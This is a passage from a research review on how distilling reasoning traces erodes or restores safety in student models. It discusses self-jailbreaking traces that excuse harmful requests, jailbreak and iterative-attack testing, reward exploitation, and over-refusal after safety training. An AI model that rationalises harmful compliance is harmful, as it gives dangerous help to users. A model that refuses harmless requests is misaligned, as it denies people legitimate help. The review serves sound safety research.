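Here p_v is the probability the student gives to token v at position t of the trace. If it gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is about 0.10. If it gives each of them 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking, but the description makes the intention clear.) For each trace, the method finds the threshold ε below which the most predictable half of the tokens fall, and trains on the rest:

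$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell(A \mid Q \oplus R) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell(r_t \mid Q \oplus R_{<t})\,\mathbb{1}[H(r_t) > \varepsilon]$$

The last factor is 1 for tokens above the threshold and 0 for the others, so the student still receives the predictable tokens as input but doesn't train on them. The number λ, which the team set to 0.1, divides the weight between the answer and the trace.

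The table shows how many replies to the 80 AdvBench requests the judge model rated safe. It also shows the students' percentage accuracy on BBH and their average accuracy across four collections of tasks that were not in the training data.

| Student | Safe replies: before / standard / SLowED | BBH: standard / SLowED | Other tasks: standard / SLowED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44 / 13 / 55 | 64.51 / 36.04 | 52.16 / 57.10 |
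| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 / 22 / 34 | 47.09 / 33.13 | 29.79 / 32.72 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 57 / 36 / 53 | 52.07 / 24.08 | 24.19 / 25.23 |

Standard distillation made all three students less safe, and SLowED prevented most or all of that loss. But SLowED also reduced accuracy on BBH, where the Qwen student scored 28 points lower than with standard distillation. The SLowED students did slightly better on the other tasks, so the restrictions mainly reduced how well they learned the kind of task they trained on.

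With only 80 requests, small differences could easily be due to chance. Qwen's apparent improvement from 44 to 55 may be one of these, but its fall from 44 to 13 is far too large. The team's significance tests compare the methods across ten epochs of a single training run, so they don't show what a second run would produce.

A more serious problem is that a reply could count as safe without being a refusal. In one of the paper's examples, the original Qwen model responds to a harmful request by repeating a meaningless string, and the judge marks the reply as safe. The SLowED student produces the same string. The checkpoints listed in the paper are raw pretrained models, not the chat versions, so the students had little or no safety training to lose. Standard distillation raised Qwen's BBH accuracy from 16.56% to 64.51%, so part of the drop in safety may have occurred simply because the model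 had learned to answer questions, including harmful ones.

The experiment also only partly supports weight drift as the cause. When Ma's team removed the weight limit but kept the masking, the Qwen student still gave 51 safe replies, compared with 44 when they kept the limit but removed the masking. The student's safety also generally rose, though it became erratic, as τ increased beyond 0.1, even though loosening the limit should have made it less safe. At τ = 10, it reached 95% after the second epoch. For Llama, SLowED reduced the weights' total movement by only about a fifth, yet the student kept most of its safe replies. What a student learns from the traces seems to matter at least as much as how far its weights move.

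### Traces that excuse the request

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, looked for the cause in the traces. Users normally jailbreak a model by tricking it into bypassing its safeguards, but these users played no trick. In its trace, the model described a request as harmful or illegal, then supposed an innocent purpose for it and complied. For example, a model asked to help with a theft might suppose that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. In other traces, the model treated the request as fiction, a hypothetical question or schoolwork, or speculated about legal exceptions and good outcomes.

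Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including three sizes of s1.1 and two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Most had learned from reasoning traces, but some had only gone through reinforcement learning, so the effect is not unique to distillation. The models answered the 313 plainly harmful requests in StrongReject, with traces limited to 500 tokens. GPT-5 rated the harmfulness of each final answer, ignoring the trace, then separately searched the trace for sentences that excused the request. Yong and Bach checked the search against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. About 94% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained an excuse, and it flagged 93% of all the traces that contained one.

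The models that Yong and Bach treated as starting points gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, compared with 60 to 95% for the reasoning models. The reasoning models' rates are higher than Zhao and colleagues' results would suggest, since s1.1-32B still refused about half of the StrongReject requests in that study. A likely reason is that Yong and Bach counted a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contained one useful detail. The s1.1 models give the cleanest comparison, since DeepSeek's two students did not begin as chat models.

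Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a reasoning trace that contained at least one excuse. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may account for the harmful answers without one.

The evidence that the models still recognise harm is strong but incomplete. In more than 85% of the cases with excuses, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. That figure partly results from the instructions to GPT-5, which defined an excuse as something that comes after the model has understood the harm. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models labelled 95 to 99% of them unsafe. But every request in that test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

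The excuses don't appear to be copied from the training data. Yong and Bach found none of the most common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in s1.1's training examples. The excuses may come from the habit of considering several readings of an ambiguous problem and picking one that leads to a solution, which helps with puzzles. A model that does this with a criminal request could pick a reading that makes an answer acceptable.

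### Measuring compliance inside the model

Yong and Bach examined s1.1-7B's internal activity to see what changes when a trace contains an excuse. As a language model processes text, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in space, and a property such as "about to comply" often corresponds to a direction in that space. A projection measures how far along that direction a point lies, much as latitude measures how far north a town is, regardless of how far east.

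Yong and Bach found the compliance direction by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model, 100 safety-related questions under opposite instructions, either to help with everything or to decline everything. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. They found a second direction, for perceived harmfulness, by instructing the model to classify requests either always as unsafe or always as safe. For an activation h at one layer and a direction v at that layer, the projection is

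$$\frac{\langle h, v \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

The brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. V joins the directions from all layers into one list, and dividing by its length puts the layers on a common scale.

At the last token of a harmful request, before it had generated any reasoning, s1.1-7B already had a strongly positive compliance score in its later layers, while the starting model had a strongly negative one. Training had therefore shifted the model towards compliance even before it could write a justification for complying.

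The excuses added to this. In 102 hand-checked cases, an excusing sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The researchers then went back to the same point in each trace and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, which changed the scores by only −0.2 and 0.1. Everything before the sentence was identical, so the difference must come from the sentence itself. However, this comparison measured changes in the activations, not in the final answers.

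A steering test dealt with the answers. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Without steering, about 90% of the answers in these cases outlined how to carry out the request. When Yong and Bach pushed the activations towards perceived harm just after an excuse, the model refused more often, and refusals increased with the strength of the push, which is set by the coefficient α. The model's internal representation of harm therefore affects its answer. All the cases were harmful, so the test can't show whether the same push would also make the model refuse harmless questions.

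The same requests counted as safe or unsafe depending on whether the researchers built the direction for perceived harm from activations on the requests or on the replies. The score fell after excuses with either method, so the evidence for that drop is stronger than the evidence for any claim about the level of perceived harm at the start.

### Repair with fifty examples

Yong and Bach also retrained s1.1-7B from its starting model, adding 50 safety examples to the roughly 1,000 reasoning examples. Each safety example includes a reasoning trace in which a harmful request is compared with a written policy and then declined. The share of StrongReject requests that received a harmful answer fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and scores on the mathematics and science tests did not drop. The same method reduced the rate in a Llama model from 81.7% to 8.1%.

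After the repair, about 37% of the traces behind the model's safe answers still contained an attempt to excuse the request, but the model refused anyway, and its compliance score had fallen. An excuse is therefore not enough to produce a harmful answer; the model must also be inclined to comply. The repaired model was weaker on requests that users had deliberately disguised. It answered 19.7% of one collection of these requests harmfully, compared with 90.7% for the original s1.1-7B.

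### Forgetting and retained awareness

Yong and Bach contrast their result with catastrophic forgetting. If training had erased the model's caution, its traces should no longer describe requests as harmful, but they still do. The excuses in these traces also explain why several student models refuse more when they skip the trace, because they then have nowhere to write an excuse.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because weight drift could cause two kinds of forgetting. A model could lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could keep that ability but lose the link between recognising harm and refusing. Yong and Bach's evidence counts only against the first kind.

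Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tested the two abilities separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 distilled traces with no harmful content, then gave them 300 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. The team then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. One probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests with about 98% accuracy. Unlike Yong and Bach's direct question, this also tested whether harmless requests could be recognised. Another probe was trained to predict whether the model would refuse, and after the fine-tuning it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

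Zhu's team concludes that the models still detect harm but no longer act on it. Another explanation is that the response is now determined later. The probes read activations at the end of the request, when the response of a model trained to reason before answering may not yet be determined. The team also found that harmful answers were concentrated in responses with long traces, which fits this explanation.

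Zhu's group also tried to prevent the damage. They found the direction that separates refusing from complying in the starting model, then penalised the student for moving along it during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \left[(h_{\text{student},\ell} - h_{\text{start},\ell}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell\right]^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, Ŝ is the safety direction at layer ℓ, the bracket measures how far the student has moved along it, M is the set of layers the penalty covers, and γ sets the penalty's strength. Unlike Slow Tuning, the penalty does not restrict changes in other directions. It reduced the rate of harmful answers to 10.0% and 11.3%, but scores on graduate-level science questions were 3.8 and 2.0 points lower than those of the starting models.

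This is better evidence for drift than the SLowED experiment, since these students began as chat models and the penalty targeted a specific change. But in the 7B model the penalty worked partly by making long traces less common, so limiting drift also removed some of the reasoning in which excuses could appear. The same kind of training did not increase harmful answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or in small models from Google and Mistral, although the two small models lost some of their reasoning ability.

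Other experiments show that the content of the reasoning matters. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.27 points. Fine-tuning on the same questions with a task that only required copying text changed it by −0.05 points, so exposure to mathematical text was not enough to cause the increase. However, copying is easy and may have changed the weights less, so the comparison doesn't rule out weight drift as the cause.

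Yan's team also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite a set of traces in two ways. One version contained shortcuts, such as justifying a first answer with assumptions instead of checking it, and the other removed them. The two versions were similar in length. Across eight models, training on the version with shortcuts raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 14.9 points. Training on the version without them raised it by an average of 1.8 points, and lowered it in five of the models. A model that assumes a user's purpose is innocent takes much the same kind of shortcut, because it relies on an assumption instead of evidence about the user.

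A reasoning trace can make a model less safe without any change in its weights, so drift can't fully explain the effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, including from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model, though the small rise in the 8B model could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in four Qwen3 models, including a rise from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32B version.

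The two explanations are compatible if training makes a student more inclined to comply and the trace then lets it justify complying. s1.1 shows signs of both, since its compliance score was high before the trace began and rose further with its excuses. In Zhao and colleagues' test, s1.1-32B showed only limited recovery when it skipped its trace, which also suggests both effects. The balance between them probably differs between students, since the OpenThinker models recovered much more.

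### Could a student explain away distress?

The habit of assuming an innocent purpose could also affect sensitive conversations. For example, a user might mention weeks without sleep, then ask for help with a mother's farewell letter to her children. A student might assume the letter is for a novel and give style advice without asking how the user is. It might also treat a question about overdoses as curiosity. In both cases, it would miss a hint that OpenAI wants its models to recognise.

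This hypothesis is untested. Yong and Bach used only plainly harmful requests, which a model should refuse. A distressed message may contain no request that needs an excuse, and an innocent reading is often correct, since many people do write novels. A reasoning trace could also help the model connect the letter with the sleepless nights. Deployed chatbots sometimes treat personal requests as creative writing, but these cases can't show that reasoning training is responsible without a comparison with the starting model.

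A direct test would give ambiguous messages to a student and its exact starting model, with thinking on and off. Clinicians would first judge which messages called for a question about the user's safety. If the hypothesis is right, the student should miss more of those messages than its starting model does, and when it misses one, it should more often assume in its trace that the user is writing fiction or is just curious. The test would also need messages from people who are writing fiction, to catch the opposite mistake of treating every sad story as a crisis.

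## Whether a student takes over its teacher's safety behaviour

Distillation copies a teacher's mathematical ability well, but it doesn't reliably copy the teacher's caution. DeepSeek's students are much less cautious than R1 on plainly harmful requests, partly because some of R1's safeguards are not in the text the students learned from. Other teams have since tried to distil safety deliberately. Some of their students refuse nearly every harmful request, while others became less safe than they were before distillation. These experiments measure refusals and unsafe answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how a student treats someone in distress.

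### Protections outside the model

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two layers of protection for R1 on DeepSeek's own service. One is trained into the weights during the last stage of reinforcement learning, when a safety reward model scored both the reasoning trace and the answer, while helpfulness scores were based only on the answer. DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring if it trains on them for longer.

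The other layer is an external risk-control system. After each round, it compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety standards, and the service uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the reply. DeepSeek reports that the system makes the service much safer, particularly against attempts to trick the model, and advises anyone who hosts R1 to build something similar.

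A student can't learn this second layer from R1's text. The system acts on a finished reply and doesn't change R1's weights, so R1 writes the same words whether or not the system is running. A developer could use such a filter to discard unsafe examples before training, and several teams have done so. The student then learns from the remaining examples but doesn't acquire the filter. Anyone who downloads and runs a student has no external protection unless they add their own.

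Even on DeepSeek's service, the system offers limited protection in a sensitive conversation. One standard forbids replies that induce self-harm or suicide, but none requires replies to acknowledge distress or suggest where to find help. A keyword list can also miss a person who only hints at suicide, and the system can retract a bad reply without providing a helpful one.

DeepSeek tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks, one of which has a category for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It judged R1 comparable to other leading models except on HarmBench, where R1 failed to refuse requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. However, the rival models' scores include the effect of their developers' filters, and DeepSeek counted a filter's automatic refusals as safe, so the comparison is weak evidence of how cautious the R1 model itself is.

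Jiang and colleagues gave R1 and its students the same requests and graded the responses with Llama Guard. The table shows the percentage that Llama Guard rated safe, counting the trace as part of the response. The disguised requests come from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that hide a harmful aim behind a story, role or other pretext.

| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
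| Qwen 1.5B student | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 7B student | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 14B student | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 32B student | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| R1 | 84.7 | 62.8 |

On plain requests, the safest student is 29 points behind its teacher. The gap is larger when a user can ask repeatedly. Jiang's team put 60 of the plain requests to each model five times, and R1 responded safely all five times to 78.3% of them, compared with 33.3% for the 70B student. On disguised requests, R1 was not very safe, and the 70B student was slightly safer.

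R1 is far larger than any of its students, and their reasoning examples were generated before R1's safety training, so these gaps don't measure how much caution was lost in distillation.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can sometimes pass from teacher to student through text unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the remaining numbers, and the student came to favour owls too. This also happened with misaligned teachers, which had learned harmful behaviour, and with code or reasoning traces in place of numbers. If R1's students had learned this way, they could have picked up its caution from mathematics alone.

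But the effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A single small training step shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and a small change Δ_T gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one step towards imitating them, with squared error as the loss and η as the step size, its weights change by

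$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The dot product cannot be negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. Since Δ_T is the change that gave the teacher its trait, the student tends to pick up some of that trait. The argument is idealised, because real students take thousands of steps and learn from sampled text, not from the teacher's full outputs.

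If the student starts from other weights, its own J replaces one of the two in the formula, and the result can be negative. R1 and its students are an extreme case because R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base and the students began as much smaller Qwen and Llama models, so their weights don't correspond one to one. There is no reason to expect R1's caution or its weaknesses to reach the students by this route, though they can still learn whatever the examples visibly contain.

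### Caution without a trace

The students seem to have learned some caution, whatever its source. They became safer when Jiang and colleagues lengthened their reasoning traces, and safer still with no trace. A fixed one-sentence trace stating that the model could answer without much thought also made them safer. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to the plain requests.

| Student | Normal trace | No trace | Fixed short trace | Prolonged trace |
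|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 |
| Llama 70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |

Some of the improvement is automatic, because a missing trace can't contain anything unsafe. That can't explain all of it, because with normal traces, more than a third of the answers from R1 and its students were unsafe even when graded without the traces. Useless answers may account for another part, since Llama Guard can rate a useless reply as safe if it contains nothing harmful.

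The result is surprising for the Qwen students, which had no safety training to preserve. They may have learned to refuse from chatbot answers in their pretraining data, or from the general examples in DeepSeek's data, some of which came from V3's fine-tuning set. If they learned it from the general examples, their caution came more from DeepSeek's ordinary chat model than from R1's reasoning. Nobody has tested this by training students with and without those examples.

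### Copying the teacher's safe answers

A simple way to distil safety is to collect a reasoning model's responses to risky prompts, discard the unsafe ones and train on the rest. Jiang's team did this to build the SafeChain data set. They took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless, and had the 70B student write five responses to each. They kept an instruction only if Llama Guard rated all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples. For comparison, they made a second set that paired the same instructions with short GPT-3.5 answers, which have no reasoning trace.

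| Student and training data | Safe, plain requests | Safe, disguised requests | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no extra training | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 7B, SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 8B, no extra training | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama 8B, SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |
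| Llama 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |

Training on SafeChain preserved most of the students' reasoning ability but left more than a third of their responses unsafe. Training on GPT-3.5's answers made the students far safer and cut their programming scores by more than half. Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety gain to OpenAI's strict moderation of GPT-3.5. Another possibility is that 40,000 examples without reasoning traces taught the students to stop reasoning before they answer. That would explain both the loss in programming and the gain in safety, which resembles the effect of removing the trace.

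SafeChain's disappointing safety gain also appears with a different teacher. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer harmful questions wrapped in standard jailbreak templates. They trained four reasoning models on 1,000 of the responses that a safety classifier had rated safe, along with 100 harmless questions and answers. They tested the models on 50 harmful questions in three forms: the original wording, a persuasive rewrite, and a version that another model revised repeatedly until the attack succeeded or the attempts ran out. For the Qwen 7B student, the share of attacks that produced an unsafe response fell only from 63.3% to 38.0%.

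Zhang, Loye and colleagues traced much of the problem to what they call weak vacillation, in which the model rejects the harmful core of a request but hesitates over its harmless-looking framing. If a prompt asks it to play a villain who explains how to build a bomb, it might rule out the bomb instructions but keep considering whether to play the villain. The classifier approves such a trace because it contains nothing dangerous. After filtering, the proportion of examples with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%.

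To test whether weak vacillation did any harm, the researchers trained the 7B student on sets of 250 examples. Removing all the other risky patterns they had identified brought no improvement, but when they removed weak vacillation as well, successful attacks fell from 45% to 21%. A student can therefore learn an unsafe habit from a safe response. However, filtering out all the risky patterns would have left only 6.6% of the examples.

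### Asking the teacher to refuse

It takes less work to tell the teacher how to behave while it writes the examples. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed that R1 often mentioned the risks of a harmful request in its trace and then complied. They first considered giving it detailed safety policies, but R1 sometimes got around them by putting a request in a less restricted category. So they chose clearly unacceptable prompts and instructed R1 to refuse explicitly, with words such as "sorry", whenever it found an obvious violation. After dropping the responses without a clear refusal, they had 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks.

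They trained five of DeepSeek's students on these examples once. The table shows each student before and after this training. The compliance score runs from 0 for no useful help with a harmful request to 1 for full help, and the XSTest columns are percentages. The reasoning column averages the published scores on two mathematics tests, one science test and one programming test.

| Student | Compliance with plain harmful requests | Harmful XSTest questions fully refused | Harmless XSTest questions fully answered | Reasoning average |
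|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 78.4 → 18.4 | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 90.0 → 9.6 | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 90.8 → 56.8 | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 94.0 → 74.8 | 68.0 → 69.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 94.0 → 79.2 | 71.0 → 69.9 |

The students stopped complying with plain requests, and their reasoning suffered little. The team's average shows almost no loss of general ability, but it includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Every student improved on that test. Without it, four of the five students lost up to two points.

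The main drawback is over-refusal. The 7B student went from fully answering nine in ten harmless questions to fewer than one in ten, although Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase in over-refusal slight. Even the 32B student refused to say how best to carry out a risky plan. The training set contained no harmless requests, so a student could lower its loss by refusing almost everything, and the smaller students nearly did. By contrast, more than half of SafeChain is harmless material. In the same team's tests, the Llama 8B student trained on it fully answered 97.6% of the harmless questions but refused only 25.0% of the harmful ones.

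A few harmless examples in the training data may be enough to correct over-refusal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues reused the RealSafe instruction with 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones, and the 7B student then refused only 5.3% of harmless questions. In a separate comparison across several kinds of safety data, over-refusal reached 54.7% without the harmless examples. However, the harmless examples and the test questions both came from XSTest, so the students may have learned to recognise XSTest questions more than harmless requests in general.

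### How much safety reasoning a student needs

The same researchers compared several ways of writing the safety examples. In their improved instruction, they told R1 to refuse immediately, without looking for other ways to fulfil the request, and to make its answer match its reasoning. They also had GPT-4o write short traces, and templated traces that check a request against eight categories of harm in turn. In the last version, every example had an empty trace and the same refusal. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the Qwen 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 32B students and Qwen3-14B.

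| Safety examples | Successful attacks | Harmless questions refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| R1's safe responses | 40.8 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| RealSafe instruction | 11.5 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| Improved instruction | 5.7 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| Short traces | 6.8 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| Templated traces | 4.2 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Empty trace, fixed refusal | 31.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

The test used only 50 harmful questions, so the small differences between the improved, short and templated traces mean little. Models evidently don't need long reasoning to refuse requests of this kind. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that the longer traces mainly add other possible reasons for the request, such as curiosity, which rarely change the decision. Yong and Bach had found that models used similar reasons to excuse harmful requests.

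The choice of teacher mattered less than the instructions it followed. Replacing R1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the rate of successful attacks on the 7B student from 38.0% to 30.0% when the student was trained on ordinary safe responses, but raised it from 6.7% to 14.7% when it was trained on the improved ones. With either teacher, the improved instruction at least halved the rate.

Training on examples with an empty reasoning trace had inconsistent results. It did not change the 7B student's vulnerability to attacks. In Qwen3-14B it cut the attack success rate from 60.0% to 1.3%, but the programming score fell from 63.9 to 25.9. It also reduced the 32B student's mathematics score from 92.2 to 52.2. One reason may be that these examples only teach a model how to respond after an empty trace. If the model still reasons when it gets a new request, the training may have no effect, and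 if it stops reasoning, it gets worse at mathematics or programming.

Self-harm is one of the eight categories in the templated traces, and GPT-4o is instructed to refuse harmful requests. A student could learn to refuse any message that mentions self-harm, even one asking for help, and its attack rate would not reveal the problem.

### Refusals that made students less safe

Training on a cautious teacher's answers can also make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The students learned only from answers, not reasoning, because OpenAI does not reveal o1-mini's traces. The team used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added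 to them, in this case about 0.5% of the parameters.

The test, MultiJail, has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, some of which were not in the training data. GPT-4o judged each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the prompts. The table shows the students' rates, along with their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

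| Student | Unsafe replies: before / all answers / simple refusals only | GSM8K: before / all answers / simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 / 13.9 / 5.9 | 70.4 / 62.6 / 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 / 21.6 / 12.0 | 60.6 / 53.0 / 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 / 8.3 / 4.0 | 92.1 / 87.5 / 87.7 |

The rates for Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen all rose after training on the full set. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the increases were statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Gemma's rate rose almost as much, to 19.8%, when the team trained all its weights instead of using LoRA, so the choice of LoRA did not cause the increase.

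Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more elaborate answers were making the students less safe. A judge model classed 57.2% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" examples, which engage with the subject while staying within the rules, for instance by explaining a controversial piece of history or handling a dangerous role-play safely. When trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training, and Gemma lost less of its safety than it did with the full set. But the smaller set also meant less training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the boundary examples caused the loss of safety. The students got worse at mathematics with either set.

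Part of the apparent loss of safety may reflect better language skills. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave invalid replies to 87% of the Swahili prompts. After training, that share was about ten points lower, and the share of unsafe replies had risen by a similar amount. The model had learned to write more coherent Swahili and used it to answer harmful requests that it had previously failed to understand.

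These students were also safer to begin with than those in the SafeChain and RealSafe experiments. DeepSeek's students gave many unsafe responses before their extra training, so even mediocre safety examples could help them. The Gemma model already avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time, and fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data is harmless. The examples used to train these students also lacked reasoning traces that explain a refusal. That may matter, since China Unicom and Yong and Bach combined safety examples with reasoning traces in their repairs, and their students largely kept their problem-solving ability.

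Removing boundary examples could be harmful in sensitive conversations. A good reply to someone who mentions suicide engages with the subject, so it would probably count as a boundary example under the study's definition. A student trained only on simple refusals would do better on MultiJail but would see fewer examples of such replies.

### What remains of the starting model

Training on traces that explain a refusal does not fully replace a student's earlier habits either. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied a method in which the teacher reads a written safety policy, uses it to reason about a request, and answers. The student then trains on the request, the trace and the answer without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang paired seven teachers, mostly DeepSeek's distilled models, with six small chat models from the Qwen,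 Llama and Gemma families. The prompts came from a collection of about 41,000 covering self-harm, harassment, crime and other subjects, and Llama Guard filtered the responses.

Larger teachers wrote safer responses to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. However, a weak teacher could seriously damage a student's general ability. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's performance on mathematics and general knowledge tests fell by about half after training with the 1.5B student as its teacher.

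The trained models were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had received an unsafe response the first time got safe ones more than half the time. To find out where the unsafe responses came from, they compared the trained student with its own starting model at every token of a prompt and response:

$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

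Here L is the number of tokens and t_{<l} is the text before token l. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two models agree on the probability of every possible next token v, and grows as they disagree. The average divergence was lower on unsafe responses, so the student behaved more like its starting model there. The two models' activations at the last token were also more alike on unsafe responses, and this similarity separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly than the divergence did.

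Pathmanathan and Huang used this finding to choose between a student's answers. The student generates eight responses, and the software picks the one whose final activation least resembles the starting model's. On three collections of harmful requests, this method reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% relative to a single response, while picking at random made almost no difference. The method also reduced scores in mathematics by 7.6% and in general knowledge by 11.4%. It still reduced successful attacks on students that had also gone through reinforcement learning for safety.

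The pattern fits the idea that the student keeps unsafe habits from its starting model even after learning the new reasoning. But the student's new refusals follow a style that its starting model never used, so a measure of distance from the starting model may only be detecting that style. When the researchers applied the same selection to ordinary chat tuning, it barely improved safety, which suggests that the effect is specific to distilled safety reasoning. A more direct test would train starting models with different unsafe habits on the same examples and check whether each student keeps the habits of its starting model.

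### Distillation without the developer's consent

Most of these teams chose their examples to make a student safer, which a company copying a rival's model has less reason to do. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported "distillation attacks" by Chinese firms, meaning large-scale collection of a model's outputs in breach of the terms of service. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, attributed over 16 million such interactions, from more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

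According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), this practice may let malicious actors reproduce a model's main capabilities without necessarily reproducing its safety measures. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the three American companies, so they also have a commercial interest in the warning. The experiments on refusals still support it. External filters stay with the original service, and a student trained only on answers about programming gets few examples of the teacher refusing. Its replies to a suicidal user would then depend mainly on its starting model and any other training the copier provides.

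## Whether distilled and reasoning models read feelings and sound empathic

No published study seems to have tested a student and its exact starting model on the same distressed conversations, either for emotional support or for messages about suicide. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compare DeepSeek's students with chat models of similar size, turn thinking mode on and off, or test whether models can name emotions. These studies cover empathy and distress, not refusals of harmful requests.

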